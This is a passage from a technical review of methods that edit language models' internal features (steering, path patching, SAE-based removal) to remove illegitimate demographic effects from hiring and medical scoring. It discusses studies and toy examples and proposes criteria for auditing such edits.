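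The clearest numbers come from methods that change a model's weights. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on StereoSet, the test that Chand and colleagues used. A neutral model prefers the stereotyped sentence 50% of the time. BiasEdit lowered that rate for Llama 3 8B from 67.7% to 45.2%, and from 68.4% to 40.3% on stereotypes about professions. It also made the model much worse at preferring meaningful sentences to irrelevant ones.

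Liu and colleagues guard against this in their method by checking the score during training. If it drops below 50% for a type of bias, they swap the examples the model is learning to avoid with those it is learning to prefer. The same model finished at 51.7%. A researcher using steering could choose the strength on one set of matched pairs and check it on another.

Even a uniform shift can work if its strength is tuned carefully. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* added one dialect vector to all inputs, at a strength chosen separately for each model. The six models then picked a continuation in the same dialect as the context 18 to 24 percentage points more often when the context was in African American English, while the rate for standard English changed by at most 3 points. Native speakers flagged the steered text as exaggerated 5% of the time, compared with 35% for the original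 output.

A uniform push probably worked here because the models' preference in standard English contexts was strong enough to persist despite it. The aim was also different, since the researchers wanted each continuation to match its context, whereas a fair résumé score should stay the same when only the dialect changes.

### Which edit fits the criterion

Shifting the feature by the same amount for every applicant is unsuited to path-specific fairness. In an additive model, the shift leaves the gap within every matched pair unchanged, and where experience counts differently depending on group, it can widen the overall gap. If it makes decisions more equal, it usually does so by moving applicants relative to a cutoff. It is still useful for experiments if it is about as large as the difference made by actually changing an applicant's name.

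A symmetric edit is appropriate when the forbidden influence runs through the inferred group and the feature encodes nothing else. It requires no label and no estimate of the penalty's size, but someone has to choose the baseline and justify it.

Group-specific correction is useful when a forbidden mediator also contains information worth keeping. In the earlier example of managers who rated group 1 half a point too low, giving everyone the same rating would remove the bias, but also all the information the ratings contain about individual performance. Adding half a point to group 1's ratings removes the bias and preserves the differences between applicants, but requires knowing who is in group 1. Chiappa and Gillam's procedure also requires this, because it uses the person's group to work out what the rating would otherwise have been.

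Adjusting by a patient's sex may be acceptable in medicine, since it is usually on record and doctors already use it. In American hiring, path-specific fairness would require adjusting by race or sex, which is legally risky. An employer might do better to find a less biased measure of performance, or to drop the ratings and accept the loss of information.

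## Limiting an edit to the illegitimate path

A symmetric edit suits a model that uses its guess about a person's group only to penalise them. A model may also use the same guess for a legitimate purpose, and then the edit removes both uses. Suppose a model scores a patient's risk of lupus as

score = 2S + 6s − 4s

where S is the severity of the symptoms the patient reports and s is the sex the model infers (0 for male, 1 for female). One component adds 6 points because lupus is more common in women. Another subtracts 4 because it discounts women's reports of their symptoms. These numbers are only illustrative. For a man and a woman who both have S = 5, the scores are:

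| Edit | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 |
| s set to 0 for every component | 10 | 10 |
| s set to 0 only for the component that discounts symptoms | 10 | 16 |

Setting s to 0 everywhere makes the scores equal by ignoring the woman's higher risk. If the biological path is legitimate and the discount is not, the fair score is 16, and the matched pair should differ by 6 points.

Researchers can make an edit more selective in several ways:

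| Limit the edit to | What researchers need to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Some features | Which features serve the forbidden use | One feature may serve both uses |
| Some token positions | Where the signal appears in the text | Other positions may carry the same signal |
| Some tasks | Which task the model is doing | One task may involve both uses |
| One later component | Which component makes the forbidden use | That component may make both uses |

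In the lupus example, only the last of these works, because a single feature serves both uses within one task.

### Edge edits and path patching

A node edit changes a component's output for everything that reads it later, while an edge edit changes it for one reader. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define an edge by its sender, its receiver and the input of the receiver that it supplies. The edit replaces that one input with some value a:

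receiver(…, s, …) becomes receiver(…, a, …)

Every other component still gets s. This is the switching of paths that Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect requires.

Path patching carries out this kind of edit with values from a second input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) writes it as one substitution inside another. Let b be the patient's real note and c a matched note that signals a man. H is the sender, R is the receiver, and F is a set of other components to hold fixed:

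R* = the value of R on input b when H = H(c) and F = F(b)

patched score = the score on input b when R = R*

For the woman in the example, this takes four runs:

1. Run the model on her real note and record the activations.
2. Run it on the matched note and record the sender's value, s = 0.
3. Run it on her real note with s = 0 and the components in F held at their recorded values. Record the output of the component that discounts symptoms, which is now 0 instead of −4.
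4. Run it on her real note again, changing only that component's output to 0. The score is 10 + 6 + 0 = 16.

Holding F fixed stops the change in s from reaching the receiver through a third component. Simpler versions hold nothing fixed, so they include those indirect paths.

This procedure avoids the recanting witness problem because a researcher can record the network's value for s under both notes and send different values to the components that use s. The researcher still needs a matched note that differs from the original only in its signal of sex.

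The main difficulty is finding the right edge. In the small version of GPT-2, each attention head or feed-forward block can read the output of every earlier one, which gives more than 11,000 edges between components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, also describe edits to a whole path from input to output. These edits are even more precise, but a deep network has too many paths to test them all. Precision doesn't help if one component makes both uses of s, as the unit h did with training and group.

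The replacement value matters too. Li and Janson distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", or inserting false information. Setting an input to zero can do both, because the component that receives the zero may treat it as meaningful. They tested this in GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to name the right person. For the median component, replacing the output with the best possible constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33% as much as replacing it with its average. Most of the apparent harm from zeroing a component therefore came from the false information. Using a value from a matched input usually avoids the most severe spoofing.

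Researchers have mainly used edge edits to understand models. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the method as a way to test claims about where in a network a behaviour arises. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) removes edges one at a time and keeps only those whose removal drops performance below a threshold, such as 80%. Miller and colleagues compare seven earlier studies that used node, edge or path edits to analyse a model's behaviour. None of the seven tried to make decisions about people fairer, and no two used the same procedure. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor differences in procedure can change the results substantially. Anyone who claims that an edge edit has blocked an illegitimate path should therefore specify which edges were changed, at which tokens and with what values.

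### Limiting an edit by position or task

Editing only some token positions is easier. On a résumé that mentions Howard University, a researcher could edit the race feature at the applicant's name and leave the university's tokens alone. The model would still infer both the applicant's training and race from the university. The edit also has to happen before the signal from the name reaches later tokens. Nguyen and Tan edited the last token of the prompt, where the model has already gathered information from the whole application, so race and qualifications may have merged.

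An edit can also apply only to some tasks. An employer could turn it on when the model scores applicants and off when the model writes to them, so that the letters still use the right pronouns. This is simple if the employer runs a separate scoring system. It doesn't help when a single task involves both legitimate and illegitimate uses of the feature, as in the lupus example.

### SHIFT: asking people which features are relevant

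In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) let people choose which features to remove. Their method, SHIFT, starts with the SAE features that most affect a classifier's accuracy on its training data. A person looks at the texts that activate each feature and the words it makes more likely, then judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero and can then retrain the classifier on what is left.

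"Sparse Feature Circuits" tests SHIFT on a classifier, built on the very small language model Pythia-70M, that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. Of the 67 features examined, 55 were judged irrelevant to the task, including features that promote words associated with women.

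The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time:

| Classifier | Profession correct | Output matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing the 55 features that contribute most to detecting gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
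| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them using gender labels, and better for the worst group. Retraining didn't make the classifier rely on gender again, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data.

SHIFT resembles the method of Kilbertus and colleagues, but it labels a network's features instead of the variables in a causal graph. It has the same limit, because each feature gets one label even if the network uses it in two ways. Marks and colleagues also estimated the effects of individual edges, but SHIFT removes a feature for every component that reads it. People can also judge only what the SAE captures, and these SAEs left 1–15% of the variation in activations unexplained.

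Most follow-up work replaced the human judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used either a language model or a probe trained to predict gender, and turned the procedure into a test of SAE quality. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also selected features with a gender probe. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which trained SAEs for rare concepts, tried removing up to 200 of the features that contributed most to detecting gender. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) returned to manual selection, and its method needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

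The human judges in SHIFT asked whether a feature was relevant to the profession, whereas a gender probe measures whether it predicts gender. In the hiring example, years of experience predict group, so a probe might select experience for removal, while a person who considers it legitimate would keep it. These follow-ups tested the method on biographies, and one also used product reviews, so they don't show how it would work on job applications.

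### Shan and Mueller's experiments

Shan and Mueller asked whether an edit can remove stereotypes while the model still recognises race and gender. In their definition, a feature should keep its effect on tasks where it is causally relevant and have no effect on other tasks. They treated matching names to races or genders as a relevant use, matching professions to races or genders as an irrelevant use, and matching professions to education levels as a mixed case.

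Each prompt gave Gemma 2 9B eight names or professions and asked for a label after each one. There were 400 names and 41 professions. The researchers selected 100 SAE units per layer, by attribution or by correlation, and set them to zero at the last token of each name or profession. They scored the profession labels by their distance from a reference distribution:

KL = Σ P(c) × log(P(c) / R(c))

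P(c) is the share of answers that gave label c, and R(c) is that label's share in the reference distribution. For race and gender, all labels had equal shares in the reference. For education, the reference was the distribution in American labour statistics. A lower score means a closer match.

The main results were:

| Units removed | Name recognition | Distance from reference | Change in distance |
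|---|---|---|---|
| Race, by attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | 0.910 → 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Race, by correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | 0.910 → 1.125 | +23.6% |
| Gender, by attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | 0.686 → 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Gender, by correlation | 87.3% → 87.5% | 0.686 → 0.656 | −4.4% |
| Education, by attribution | Not applicable | 1.692 → 2.969 | +75.5% |
| Education, by correlation | Not applicable | 1.692 → 1.172 | −30.7% |

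The race result is the strongest. Removing units chosen by attribution cut stereotyping by about a third and lowered name recognition by a relative 2.1%. Labels became much more even for sheriffs, engineers, cashiers and developers, but less even for janitors, sewers, carpenters and counsellors.

The gender result is weak. If the logarithms are base 2, as the largest reported changes imply, a profession always labeled with the same gender scores 1 and an even split scores 0. A fall from 0.686 to 0.644 is then like going from about 94% of labels for one gender to 93%. Nearly all of the average change comes from three professions (cook, CEO and supervisor), and most of the others didn't change.

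For education, removing units chosen by attribution made the model default to "Bachelor" for many professions, which Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". The share of teachers labelled "Bachelor" rose from 75% to 100%. The labels for counsellors went from 75% "Master" and 25% "Bachelor" to 86% "Bachelor" and 14% "High school". Removing units chosen by correlation spread the labels out and brought the average closer to the labour statistics, but it made the labels for lawyers less accurate. The share of lawyers labelled "Doctoral" fell from 100% to 43%, although American lawyers normally need a doctoral-level law degree.

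The effects of the edits also depended on the prompt's format. When the label had to come before the name or profession, every race edit reduced name recognition and increased racial stereotyping. Even with the original format, removing attribution units raised perplexity, a measure of how unusual the output text is, by 30% on average. The increase was 3.4% for the best race edit and 70.5% when the researchers chose units by their effect on matching professions to genders.

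Shan and Mueller also tested the gender edits on 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. On the 240 where the right answer goes against a stereotype, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% when attribution was used to choose the units. This is better evidence that the edit reduces reliance on stereotypes, because each sentence has a right answer. But the choice of method mattered little here, since the other ways of choosing units reached 78.3% to 78.9%.

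### Why these results do not measure a path-specific effect

In these tests, the model is given a profession and assigns a race, whereas an employer's model is given an applicant's race and assigns a score. A model could assign races to professions at random and still take 8 points off every application with a group 1 name. It would get a perfect stereotyping score and could recognise every name, but the path from name to score would be fully active.

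Path-specific fairness doesn't aim to give every race an equal share either. In the hiring example, the fair scores still average 70 and 60.

Good name recognition after an edit shows that the model kept one use of race, but it doesn't show whether qualifications still influence the model as before. Some of the top attribution units respond to technical or formal language, and these may also help a model recognise a good engineer. Removing them could make a résumé scorer worse at assessing candidates without affecting name recognition.

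The edit may also have impaired recognition more than the drop in accuracy suggests. Shan and Mueller chose the race units in the best edit for their effect on matching names to races, yet removing them lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Other units may have compensated. The model may also have become less confident without changing its top answer, and accuracy doesn't measure confidence.

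To test the path-specific effect, researchers would need to have the model score résumés while they change the name and the experience separately. Limiting the edit to certain tasks can't replace this test, because résumé scoring may itself use the same feature in both permitted and forbidden ways.

### Race in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, ran a test closer to this one. They searched the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 for SAE units that predict a patient's race from a hospital discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. In both models, the most predictive unit responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

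They first steered with this unit while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients flagged rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Steering with a unit for White patients had little effect. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race. The researchers had picked a steering strength that produced many "yes" answers without garbling the text, so these figures measure the unit's effect under strong steering, not its effect when the models read ordinary notes.

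Setting the unit to zero worked well on a simple task. When the researchers asked the smaller model to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and zeroing the unit lowered it to 46%. The pattern was similar for gestational hypertension (85%, 71% and 52%) and, in the larger model, for uterine fibroids (99%, 84% and 73%). The right figures are hard to determine, because the last two conditions are more common among Black women.

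For the next tasks, the researchers created matched pairs by inserting "African-American" or "white" into the same note. They asked the model whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication, and measured its internal score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Before any edit, the stated race shifted this difference by 0.15 to 0.51 in each of five tests. One shift favoured Black patients, as the smaller model was more likely to offer them pain medication.

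They then set seven race-related units to zero in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The racial gap didn't change in three of the five tests. It fell from 0.51 to 0.46 for fibroids and from 0.18 to 0.15 for gestational hypertension. Editing five layers at once did no better. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests but overcorrected in the cocaine test.

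Ahsan and Wallace also report that the edit changed the overall difference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. The edit failed because the gap between matched notes remained, not because this change was small. An edit that removed only the effect of race should also leave most of the answer unchanged.

Together, the experiments show that a unit can have a large effect when researchers push it and still account for little of the bias in realistic notes. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in those notes, information about race is more spread out across units and more mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing more units could also remove medical evidence such as cocaine use, which is medically relevant in some notes even though it can act as a proxy for race in others.

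This is also why they don't aim for demographic parity. Requiring equal rates of diagnosis across races could force a model to ignore clinical facts that differ between groups.

Gender may be easier to edit selectively than race. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that information about gender was concentrated in the middle feed-forward layers. Replacing activations there changed the patients the models invented and the models' predictions of depression risk. Information about race was more spread out, and the researchers could only partly change it.

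### When a model needs to recognise race

Removing a model's internal representation of race can also make its behaviour more biased. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model before and after alignment, the training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. In a word-association task, the model had to assign "black" or "white" to negative words. An unbiased model would choose "black" about half the time. This model chose it 64.1% of the time before alignment and 91.4% after, even though alignment had reduced its agreement with openly racist statements.

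The researchers' explanation is that the aligned model seemed to treat the ambiguous words "black" and "white" as colours, so whatever restraint it had learned about race did not apply. When the prompts included names that signalled race, the figure for aligned models fell to 38.5%.

This experiment did not edit any features, and a word-association task is far from a hiring decision. But it suggests a way for a symmetric edit to backfire. Suppose a résumé scorer penalises a dialect d directly and has also learned to compensate when it recognises the applicant's group:

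score = 40 + 5 × experience − 8d + 8g

If d and g are both 1 for a group 1 applicant and 0 for everyone else, the two terms cancel and equally experienced applicants get equal scores. Setting g to 0 for everyone removes the compensation and leaves an 8-point penalty. A researcher who assumed that every effect of the inferred group was harmful would have made a fair outcome unfair. Testing the unedited model on pairs that differ in dialect would show that there was no gap to correct.

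### Imposing the criterion outside the network

An alternative is to leave the network alone and control what goes into it. Okanović and colleagues do this for invented profiles. Their method, Causally Fair Generation, works in four main steps:

1. Estimate from population data how attributes such as sex, education and salary are related.
2. Use a causal graph to change those relationships so that the forbidden effects disappear.
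3. Draw a complete set of attributes for one person from the changed data.
4. Tell the language model to write a profile with exactly those attributes.

Naming education alone as a business necessity meets the "backward closed" condition described earlier, but naming employment alone does not. With employment alone, the method has to assume that people keep their rank, which no data can confirm. For example, it assumes that a woman whose salary is at the 70th percentile for women like her would have been at the 70th percentile for comparable men had she been a man.

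Okanović and colleagues tested four models on three American surveys and a synthetic population. When they chose to remove every effect of the protected attribute, the average gap between groups fell from 8.65 to 0.64 percentage points for intermediate outcomes such as income or obesity, and from 6.56 to 0.54 points for final outcomes such as salary or diabetes.

They then permitted paths through education in the synthetic population. The gap between women and men in the chance of earning less than $50,000 fell from 9.27 to 4.15 points, so the method kept part of the gap, as intended. But the totals don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the permitted paths. Removing only the direct effect was also incomplete, reducing that effect from 6.65 to 2.25 points.

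The method needs no access to a model's weights, so it works with closed models. It also gives similar results across models, mainly because so little is left for the model to determine. The text matched the specified attributes 98.7% to 99.99% of the time. The method does need relevant population data and a credible causal graph.

Scoring real applicants is a different problem, because their education and experience already reflect any forbidden paths. When a user supplies such facts in a profile, Okanović and colleagues suggest replacing them with the values the person would have had at the baseline. This is harmless for an invented person, but a real applicant would be scored on a record that isn't theirs, with an adjustment that depends on their group. An internal edit to the inferred group leaves the record unchanged.

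Prompting is simpler and also works with closed models. *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal graph of how social information reaches a model's decision, and designs prompts to weaken particular paths. Some prompts discourage biased reasoning. Others encourage reasoning from facts by replacing social information with neutral labels, asking the model a basic question about the case, and then asking the original question with that answer included.

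Their stated goal is stricter than path-specific fairness. They call a decision unbiased if it is statistically independent of the attribute, so even the 10-point gap through experience in the hiring example would count as bias. They accept that some dependence is appropriate, such as that of medical treatment on a patient's sex, but their method addresses only the objectionable kind.

The neutral-label procedure may come closer to path-specific fairness than its goal does. If an employer replaced each name with "Applicant A" and left the work history alone, the model would no longer have the signal from the name but would still have the applicant's experience. Other signals, such as a university or a dialect, would remain unless the employer removed them too. The last step gives the model the original details again, so the name can still affect the final answer.

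Simple instructions did better than removing features in most of Ahsan and Wallace's matched tests, but they often failed in the hiring experiments described earlier. An employer who can hide the name before scoring doesn't have to rely on the model to ignore it when told to.

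## What a steering experiment has to show

An employer who edits the model instead needs evidence that the edit removes the illegitimate effect and keeps the legitimate one. In the hiring example, where score = 40 + 5 × experience − 8g, a successful edit would give these results:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost when the name changes from group 0 to group 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Points gained per extra year, group 0 names | 5 | 5 |
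| Points gained per extra year, group 1 names | 5 | 5 |
| Points lost when the name changes, using a control edit of the same size | 8 | 8 |

Most published tests cover only the first row.

### Fixing the graph and the edit in advance

The researcher should first write down the causal graph, whether each path counts as fair, and the baseline value. Otherwise, anyone can explain away a remaining gap by relabelling the path that produces it. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that lenders publish their graph before using a model and attach a digital fingerprint of the graph to every decision, which would expose later changes to it.

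They also tested how an incorrect graph affects the audit. In simulated credit data, they planted a direct penalty for women and measured how many decisions changed when sex changed along forbidden paths only. With the correct graph, 43% changed. When they left the direct path out of the graph, the figure fell to 1.2%, the same as for a model with no planted bias. An audit can't vary a path that its graph omits, so this result is almost true by definition, but a lender could leave out a path by accident or on purpose. Adding an arrow that did not exist barely changed the result (44.5%), so it is safer to draw too many arrows than too few.

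Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an edit to a model's internal features, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether the test removes a signal or restores one. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports the best one will overstate how well the edit works.

The prompt and answer format can matter just as much. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, three commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points when the prompt included Meta's company description and the models answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, then returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10%. A test should therefore use the employer's own prompt and format. Nguyen and Tan looked for prompts that made their models biased, which makes sense for studying how bias works. But a gap chosen for its size will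 tend to shrink on new data even without an edit, so the "before" measurement should use new applicants.

### Measuring the forbidden effect

The researcher scores each résumé with a group 0 name and with a group 1 name, before and after the edit. The sample should include qualifications typical of each group, because the penalty can depend on experience. In the earlier model, a year of experience was worth 5 points in group 0 and 3 in group 1.

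Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the average gap, so the researcher should also report how many pairs received different decisions. These résumés should not include any used to find the feature or tune the edit.

### Measuring what qualifications are still worth

Next, the researcher holds the name fixed, varies experience and education, and repeats this for each group. The target depends on which group is the baseline. In the model just mentioned, with group 0 as the baseline, a year should be worth 5 points in both groups after the edit. The researcher can't check this with matched pairs, as the example of Ann, Bea and Cleo showed.

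Wang and colleagues provide a good reason to run this test. The pre-trained models in their study, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, showed only small demographic effects, but they also hardly responded to qualifications. In matched models, instruction training raised the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352% and the advantages for female and Black candidates about fivefold. An edit that made a model ignore its input again would therefore look like a success in a matched-pair comparison.

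The test set should include incomplete résumés too. When a profile left out work experience, the instruction-trained models penalised female, Black and disabled candidates more heavily than other candidates. A model that treats complete résumés equally may therefore still use a person's group to fill in what is missing.

### New signals, other attributes and tasks that need the attribute

An edit fitted to names may miss racial signals in a dialect, an address or a college. Karvonen and Marks's college test is the best published check for this problem, because they found the race direction without using college affiliations. For each new signal, the researcher needs to judge whether its influence is fair and test the edit on new pairs of applicants with equal qualifications. When the signal is a college, the researcher also needs the comparison suggested earlier, between colleges with the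 same racial signal but different academic strengths.

A steering experiment should also test attributes that the edit did not target. In Wang and colleagues' study, the training that helped female and Black candidates also increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The study used retraining rather than feature edits, but an audit of race and sex alone would have missed this harm. The study found no significant interactions between the three attributes, so testing each one separately may have been enough for those models. An edited model could still treat Black women differently from what the separate results for race and sex would suggest.

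A model needs the attribute for some tasks, such as estimating the risk of lupus or choosing the right pronouns in a letter. General exams such as MMLU don't cover these tasks, so the researcher has to check each one that the edited model will perform.

### Control directions

A large enough disturbance to a model's internal features, in any direction, can shrink a gap between groups. Nguyen and Tan note that reducing bias only requires disturbing part of the race subspace, whereas successfully swapping race between two applicants requires much more precision. This may be why removing a random subspace also reduced bias in their hiring transfer test.

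Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how much difference controls can make in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*. They tried to stop three language models from revealing memorised personal data by editing SAE features, in 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. Seventeen of the 36 edits made the private text less probable, but only one also had at least five times the effect of a random vector of the same size and pushed the private text down the model's ranking of possible outputs. Three edits passed when the researchers required only twice the random vector's effect.

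Random vectors can also be too weak a control, because they mostly point in directions along which activations never vary. One feature in a Llama model had a stronger effect than the random vectors but a weaker effect than 14 of 20 other SAE directions. For the edit that passed, none of the 20 had a comparable effect. A control should therefore include directions that the model uses for other things.

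A natural control for a fairness edit is the same-race name difference that Tripathy and Buckmann used, scaled up to the size of the main edit. The control should also be the same kind of edit as the main one. Nguyen and Tan's main method averages values within the race subspace, but their random control removes a subspace. Averaging within a random subspace would have been a closer match.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* reports the right combination of measurements, but for a different kind of bias. Steering along the fitted direction corrected 7% to 20% of the errors caused by misleading cues and kept at least 90% of correct answers correct. Steering along a random direction at the same strength corrected under 5% of the errors. Each comparison used only one random direction, which is a weakness.

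### When an edit works through an unused pathway

An edit can outperform its controls without working through the feature the model normally uses. In the earlier example with units a, b and c, editing a mixture of a and b made the scores look fair while c, the real penalty, stayed active. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, describes this problem. In the paper's terms, unit a is the disconnected part of the mixture because no later component uses it, and unit b is the dormant part because it could change the output but normally has the same value for both inputs.

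Makelov and his co-authors used DAS to find such a direction in a model that had to predict which of two names would come next in a sentence. The direction was in a feed-forward layer and seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

The inventors of DAS disagree about what this means. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and his co-authors trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides are closer than this suggests, since Makelov and his co-authors also use DAS to find a direction they consider genuine. It is in the residual stream, where they think illusions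 are less likely.

Nguyen and Tan searched the residual stream, which lowers the risk for their race subspaces. A plain difference of means should be even safer, because the dormant part has the same average in both groups and so cancels in the subtraction.

An employer needs to know whether the edit will keep working when the input changes. One check is to delete the part of the direction that no later component uses and repeat the swap. If the direction is a genuine feature, the swap should still have its effect. In the example, only the dormant part would remain, and copying it would change nothing because it is the same in both runs. In a feed-forward layer, the unused directions can be identified exactly from the output weights.

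### When later layers compensate

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a feature doesn't matter because removing it changes nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that components which are normally dormant can become active when researchers disable an earlier one. Suppose the hiring model has a backup of this kind:

score = 40 + 5 × experience − 8g₁ − 8 × max(0, g₂ − g₁)

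On every ordinary résumé, g₁ and g₂ both equal the inferred group, so the last term is 0. Edits to the features give these results:

| Edit | Gap in a matched pair |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| g₁ set to 0 | 8 |
| g₁ set to 0.5 | 4 |
| g₁ and g₂ both set to 0 | 0 |

Setting g₁ to 0 activates the backup, which restores the whole penalty, so a researcher who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that g₁ has no effect. However, raising g₁ from 0 to 1 in a group 0 applicant's run lowers the score by 8 points. When inserting a signal has an effect and removing it does not, a backup is a likely explanation. The researcher can then use path patching to repeat the removal while holding the suspected backup at its original value, which in this example would reduce the gap to 0.

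Compensation doesn't bias the final measurement of the gap, which already includes it. But compensation might occur for some résumés and not others, so the edit could fail on applicants unlike those in the test. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, which gives later layers less opportunity to rebuild the signal.

### What PopResume measures

Yu and colleagues' PopResume dataset is useful here because it measures permitted and forbidden paths separately, although it doesn't test edits. It contains 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Four language models scored the résumés as text, and four models that accept images scored them as pictures, with and without a synthetic photo. Scores ran from 0 to 100. Five occupations, three formats, two attributes (sex and race) and four models per format make 120 cases.

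Yu and colleagues divide each group difference into a direct effect, an effect through qualifications and an effect through proxies. When names change what qualifications are worth, the size of each part depends on which one changes first. Take the earlier formula

score = 40 + 5 × experience − 8g − g × experience

where the model infers g from the name. Moving from group 0's average of 6 years to group 1's average of 4 costs 10 points if the name stays in group 0, but 8 points if the name has already changed. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which gives 9 points for experience and 13 for the name.

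They describe five patterns, and a case can show more than one:

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé does not state the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

The 49 direct effects are puzzling. Without a photo, the model sees only the résumé, and fixed rules generated every line of it from the person's name, state, education, experience and age. With those held constant, sex has no other way to affect the score, so its direct effect should be zero. Yu and colleagues explain that models infer the attribute from names or education and then use it, but by their own definitions, influence that starts from a name is part of the proxy effect.

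The way they grouped the data probably explains at least part of this. To keep the estimates stable, they replaced each first name with a broad category. A name counts as male or female if more than 75% of the people with that name are of that sex, and as neutral otherwise. Within the neutral category, women will still tend to have more feminine names than men. If a model reacts to that difference, the method counts the result as a direct effect of sex, even though the name caused it.

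Education's legitimate influence can be mistaken for a direct effect of sex in the same way, because they also merged seven levels of education into three. Suppose a bachelor's degree is worth 10 points more than an associate degree, and the two share a category in which 60% of men and 50% of women have a bachelor's. Men would then appear to have a direct advantage of 1 point even if the model didn't use sex at all. Many of the estimated direct effects are smaller than that.

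A lack of comparable people may add to the problem. Few men have female-typical names, so the data contain little information about how a model would treat such men. For accountants' text résumés scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, men had an overall advantage of 1.1 points. The method divides this into a direct effect of +5.3 points, −6.2 through proxies and +2.0 through qualifications. Large effects that almost cancel can be real, but they are also expected when a method cannot easily separate sex from first names.

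I can't tell how many of the 49 cases would remain under a finer grouping. Since Yu and colleagues control the résumés, they could more simply replace each woman's name with one drawn from the men's names, score the résumé again and measure the change without any categories. An editing experiment should use résumés rewritten this way wherever possible.

Photos add a signal of sex and race that isn't in the list of proxies. When InternVL2 8B scored construction labourers, the direct advantage for men was 0.1 points without photos and 7.4 points with them. This is much more convincing as a direct effect, although the generated photos might also differ in other ways, such as hairstyle.

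### Planting a known bias

Nobody knows how biased a real model is along each path, so Yu and colleagues can't check their estimates against the true values. For future work, they propose building models with a known bias that runs through, for example, a name or an education level, and testing whether their method recovers it.

Planting a known bias in a model would let researchers check an edit against a known correct result. They could train one scorer with an 8-point penalty for group 1 names and another with no penalty. The edit should remove the 8-point penalty from the first scorer and change nothing in the second. A method that "corrects" the unbiased scorer would fail, and a test on biased models alone would not reveal this flaw.

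*Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses FairCVdb, which could supply some of the materials for a steering experiment. The dataset has 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles with both unbiased and gender-biased scores. A researcher could train a model on the biased scores, edit its internal features, and compare the edited model's predictions with the unbiased scores for each applicant.

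*BiasGym* (2025) plants a bias in a language model by training a special token on stereotyped paragraphs, then steers the model away from that bias. However, its steering vector comes partly from the same paragraphs. This makes the problem easier than removing a bias learned in ordinary training, where a researcher doesn't know which texts caused it.

A planted bias may also be stored more simply than one learned from ordinary text, perhaps in a single direction. An edit that fails to remove a planted bias is probably not worth using, but an edit that succeeds still needs testing on the employer's own model.

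### Why a non-significant gap is not enough

After an edit, researchers often want to report that the remaining gap is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the gap is small. Tripathy and Buckmann's unedited mortgage model is a good case to work through. Of its 1,500 matched pairs, 12 favoured the White name and 10 the Black name, which gives:

gap = (12 − 10) / 1,500 = 0.13 percentage points

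standard error = √(12 + 10 − (12 − 10)² / 1,500) / 1,500 = 0.31 percentage points

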